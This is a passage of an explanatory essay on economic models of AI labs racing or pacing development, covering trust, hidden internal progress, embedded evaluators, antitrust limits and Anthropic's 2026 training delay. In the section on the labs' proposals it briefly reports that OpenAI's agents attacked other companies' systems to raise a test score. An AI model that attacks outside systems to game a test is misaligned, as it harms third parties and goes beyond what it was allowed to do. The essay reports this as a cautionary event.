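If firms learn sooner that a rival has stopped, stopping first becomes more attractive, because a willing rival follows sooner. But a joint stop becomes harder, because each firm loses little by waiting for proof that the other has stopped. With trust of 50 per cent, the firms can stop together if the news takes three years, but they always race if it takes two. If it takes one year, it is worthwhile for a firm to stop first.

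Even then, two firms that are both willing to stop can end up racing forever. With a one-year delay, the probability of this is up to 32 per cent if trust is 50 per cent, and up to 2 per cent if trust is 80 per cent. If trust is below 20 per cent, the firms always race, however fast the news travels.

### Slowing down without giving up

A lab that delays a training run can usually start it later. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the same two economists, therefore lets each firm change its speed at any time, from zero (a pause) to one (full speed). Safety research makes capabilities safe up to some level, which rises at a constant speed g, slower than full speed. A disaster can happen only while the more capable firm is above that level. Pacing means that the firms advance together at speed g, as fast as safety allows.

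Racing gives both firms better products sooner. With the profit figures from the last example and g at a half, each firm's profit grows by an extra 5 percentage points a year if both race instead of pacing. Pacing can last only if the danger outweighs this extra growth:

λ_eff ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

Here λ_eff is the effective hazard. If the actual hazard rises as firms move further beyond the safe level, λ_eff is the constant hazard that would make racing equally unattractive.

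In the example, firms that start even with each other at the safe level can't keep pacing if the effective hazard is below 5 per cent a year. Between 5 and 15 per cent, pacing and racing are both equilibria, much as joint late adoption and a race could both be in the timing model. Above 15 per cent, which is the value of (1 − g)α here, permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader would sometimes slow down even if its rival never did.

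In the middle range, firms can sustain pacing by threatening to race. Each keeps to the safe speed as long as the other does, and races forever if the other departs from it. The threat is credible because racing is a firm's best response to a rival that races.

In one equilibrium, the leader gives up its lead by holding the frontier at the safe level while the firm that is behind races to catch up. Waiting makes sense for the leader only if the rival will slow down once they are level. In a numerical example in the paper, a leader that waits for a rival which then keeps racing ends up with 1.5 per cent less than if it had raced throughout, and even this small loss is enough to make the leader race.

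### Why hidden progress makes cheating attractive

Labs often have internal models that are more capable than the ones they sell. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models this as a release lag of L years, during which a new capability earns nothing, adds no danger and stays hidden from the rival. A firm that starts to race can therefore gain a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival responds, where g is the rival's pace as a fraction of full speed. If g is one half, an eight-month lag gives the firm a lead worth four months of full-speed progress.

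If the hazard is a constant λ whenever the frontier is above the safe level, cheating is worth

B(L) = (1 − e^(−mL))/m + e^(−mL)/n,

where m = r − α + βg + λ and n = r − α + β + λ. The first term covers the period when the rival is still pacing, and the second covers the race that follows. Pacing is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)), or 6.67 in the example. With a hazard of 6 per cent, cheating is worth 6.25 if the rival sees it immediately, but 6.86 if there is a lag of a year. Pacing can last only if L is no longer than L*, the lag at which cheating and pacing are worth the same.

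| Yearly hazard above the safe level | Longest release lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | None |
| 5.5% | 4 months |
| 6% | 8 months |
| 7% | 17 months |
| 10% | 4 years |
| 15% or more | Any |

When firms only slightly prefer pacing to racing, a few months of secrecy can be enough to make pacing fail. The paper suggests that an outside evaluator working inside each lab could shorten that period by revealing internal progress before release.

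### What the labs have proposed

Calls to pace AI development grew stronger over the summer of 2026. OpenAI's agents had attacked other companies' systems, including Hugging Face's, while trying to raise their score on a test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause its own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In July, staff at the frontier labs published an open letter warning that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Fortune, 2026). More than 1,300 people eventually signed it.

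In September, Amodei proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Labs would give embedded outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments would then seek a global arrangement. Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Altman, Hassabis and Musk expressed support for pacing.

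The legislation that Amodei (2026) outlined in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* at the end of November would limit how fast AI can be used to improve itself, in addition to providing for risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that it would also allow for "blocking the training or deployment of models" that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. This closely resembles pacing in the model, where the frontier may advance only as fast as the safe level. But a lab wouldn't have to rely on its rivals' willingness to retaliate, because the government would stop any lab that went too fast. However, regulators would have to judge what is safe, which the firms in the model know exactly.

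### Anthropic's delay

Amodei announced at the same time that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Anthropic wants to use the time to improve its security and the model's alignment. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company is also moving more than 100 technical staff to safety work. It will also wait 14 days before using a new model to help improve later ones.

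StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes Amodei's argument that six weeks is "very substantial" when American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. By the earlier estimate from OpenRouter, a lab that falls three and a half months behind loses about half its market share, so Amodei's point is fair, and Anthropic could lose significant market share if the pause delayed its finished model by the full six weeks.

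The effect on everyone's safety is probably much smaller. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, a response from the AI Futures Project, calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction that doesn't go far enough. A lab that slows down alone can't postpone the first dangerous system by more than its lead over the next lab. If Anthropic would have built that system a week before OpenAI, a six-month delay by Anthropic would postpone it by only a week, unless OpenAI slowed down too.

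### Has anyone followed?

Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, reported that Anthropic wanted other companies to delay too, and asked whether any would. No rival appears to have announced a matching delay by 5 December. OpenAI paused earlier in response to its own incident, so its pause isn't evidence that one lab's restraint leads to another's.

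Five days is too short to conclude much, especially since labs keep their training schedules private. A rival that kept going might not be rejecting cooperation, since a follower in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* races until it catches up, then slows down. But the leading labs' released models were already about level in October. If OpenAI or Google pulled clearly ahead during Anthropic's delay and kept accelerating, that would be good evidence that they are racing.

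Anthropic also gave its rivals little reason to respond. It explained the delay by its own standards for security and alignment, rather than offering it in exchange for similar delays by rivals. The delay signals that Anthropic is willing to slow down, which should raise its rivals' trust, but they can benefit from it without doing anything in return. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, made a similar point about Anthropic's earlier slowdowns, telling Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions.

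### Could the labs legally agree to wait?

American competition law may prevent rivals from making the agreement that would work best. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade, and courts usually condemn a deal between competitors to limit output without considering its justification. Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause could count as such a deal. The terms that would make a pause effective, such as verification and penalties for defection, would also help prove that an illegal agreement existed. Even if a court considered the reasons for a pause, it might not accept safety as a justification. The Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from an engineering association that had banned competitive bidding.

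A lab that pauses alone makes no agreement, so the law is no obstacle to Anthropic's delay. The threat in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* doesn't need a contract either, since each firm only has to watch its rival and respond. But the labs would have to reach the same view of what speed is safe without negotiating, and a court might treat an exchange of public promises as an agreement. Felstead also considers an arrangement in which each lab contracts separately with a common auditor. This would be easier to defend, but if one lab failed a test, another would still have to restrict its output.

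Felstead prefers a statute that requires labs to stop at certain capability thresholds, because labs that obey a law are not conspiring. Amodei also accepts that some kinds of coordination need government support. The legal objection is therefore strong against a private agreement but not against legislation.

### What about rivals outside the agreement?

A law in one country doesn't bind labs elsewhere. Amodei estimates that Chinese models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind American ones, so a long American slowdown could give China the lead. In the terms of *Racing to Ruin*, a rival not bound by the agreement may be one that never stops.

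How serious this is depends on how much safer a lab can make its model in the time available. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, examines a rule that caps the monthly risk of catastrophe but delays no capability by more than a year, roughly the time the AI Futures Project thinks an outside rival would need to catch up. In Gan's scenario, development takes 18 months at full speed, so the rule allows 30. Safety research must make the final model about 57 times less dangerous, which takes at least 17 months even if the lab uses all its computing for safety. A lab can therefore meet both the risk cap and the 30-month limit only if safety research is at least 57 per cent as productive as the scenario assumes.

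A lab can wait by working only on safety at first and then repeating the original development path. In the scenario, computing power quadruples each year, so a lab that starts a year late can do the same capability research with an eighth of its computing instead of half. At the lowest productivity for which this plan works, the plan cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 per cent to 8 per cent.

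Amodei thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland expects reducing it to take many years, far longer than America's lead, and so considers a deal with China necessary. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time for negotiations, and resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless. Amodei opposes a pause because it might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. Their disagreement is hard to settle because nobody has measured how productive safety research is. Domestic rules would still have a use if Lifland is right, since a deal with China would also need a way to control American labs.

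### Could a lab train in secret?

A secret training run would lengthen the release lag and make cheating more attractive. Large runs are hard to hide completely because they need a lot of chips and power, and cloud providers can tell whether a customer is training or running a model. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* notes that it is harder to tell safety research from capability research. Even genuine safety research may make a model more capable. A rule against all training would be easier to check than one that allowed only safety work, but it would stop some of the research the pause was meant to make time for.

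Embedded evaluators could see more than a cloud provider can. Karpf, a critic of Amodei's plan, objects in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that the bank supervisors Amodei takes as a model are effective only because they are backed by serious government penalties. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the penalty is instead that the rival resumes racing, but the rival can respond only to what it knows. If evaluators report only to their host lab, or to a regulator that keeps their findings secret, the lag between rivals stays as long as before. Evaluators would have to tell competitors at least whether a lab was keeping to the agreed pace, which they could do without revealing how its models work.

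### Would the rules protect the leaders?

Critics suspect that leading labs want to slow the race because they are ahead. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* warns of regulatory capture, in which a dominant company shapes rules to protect itself from competitors. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slowdown, and that the industry can't be trusted to regulate itself.

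Amodei's proposals partly guard against this. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that complying with the rules shouldn't shield a company from liability. A company that mainly wanted protection would probably ask for the opposite on both points. Anthropic also loses something by delaying, though much less than it would gain from a rule that kept competitors out.

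The rule's design matters more than its proposers' motives. A rule that slowed every lab by the same proportion would tend to preserve the leader's advantage, and expensive tests for all models would burden small companies most. A limit that applied only at the frontier would let followers catch up while the leader waited, as they do in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Amodei's capability thresholds could work this way if less capable models were exempt from the most expensive requirements. The leading labs would then have the most to lose from the rule, at least until their rivals caught up.
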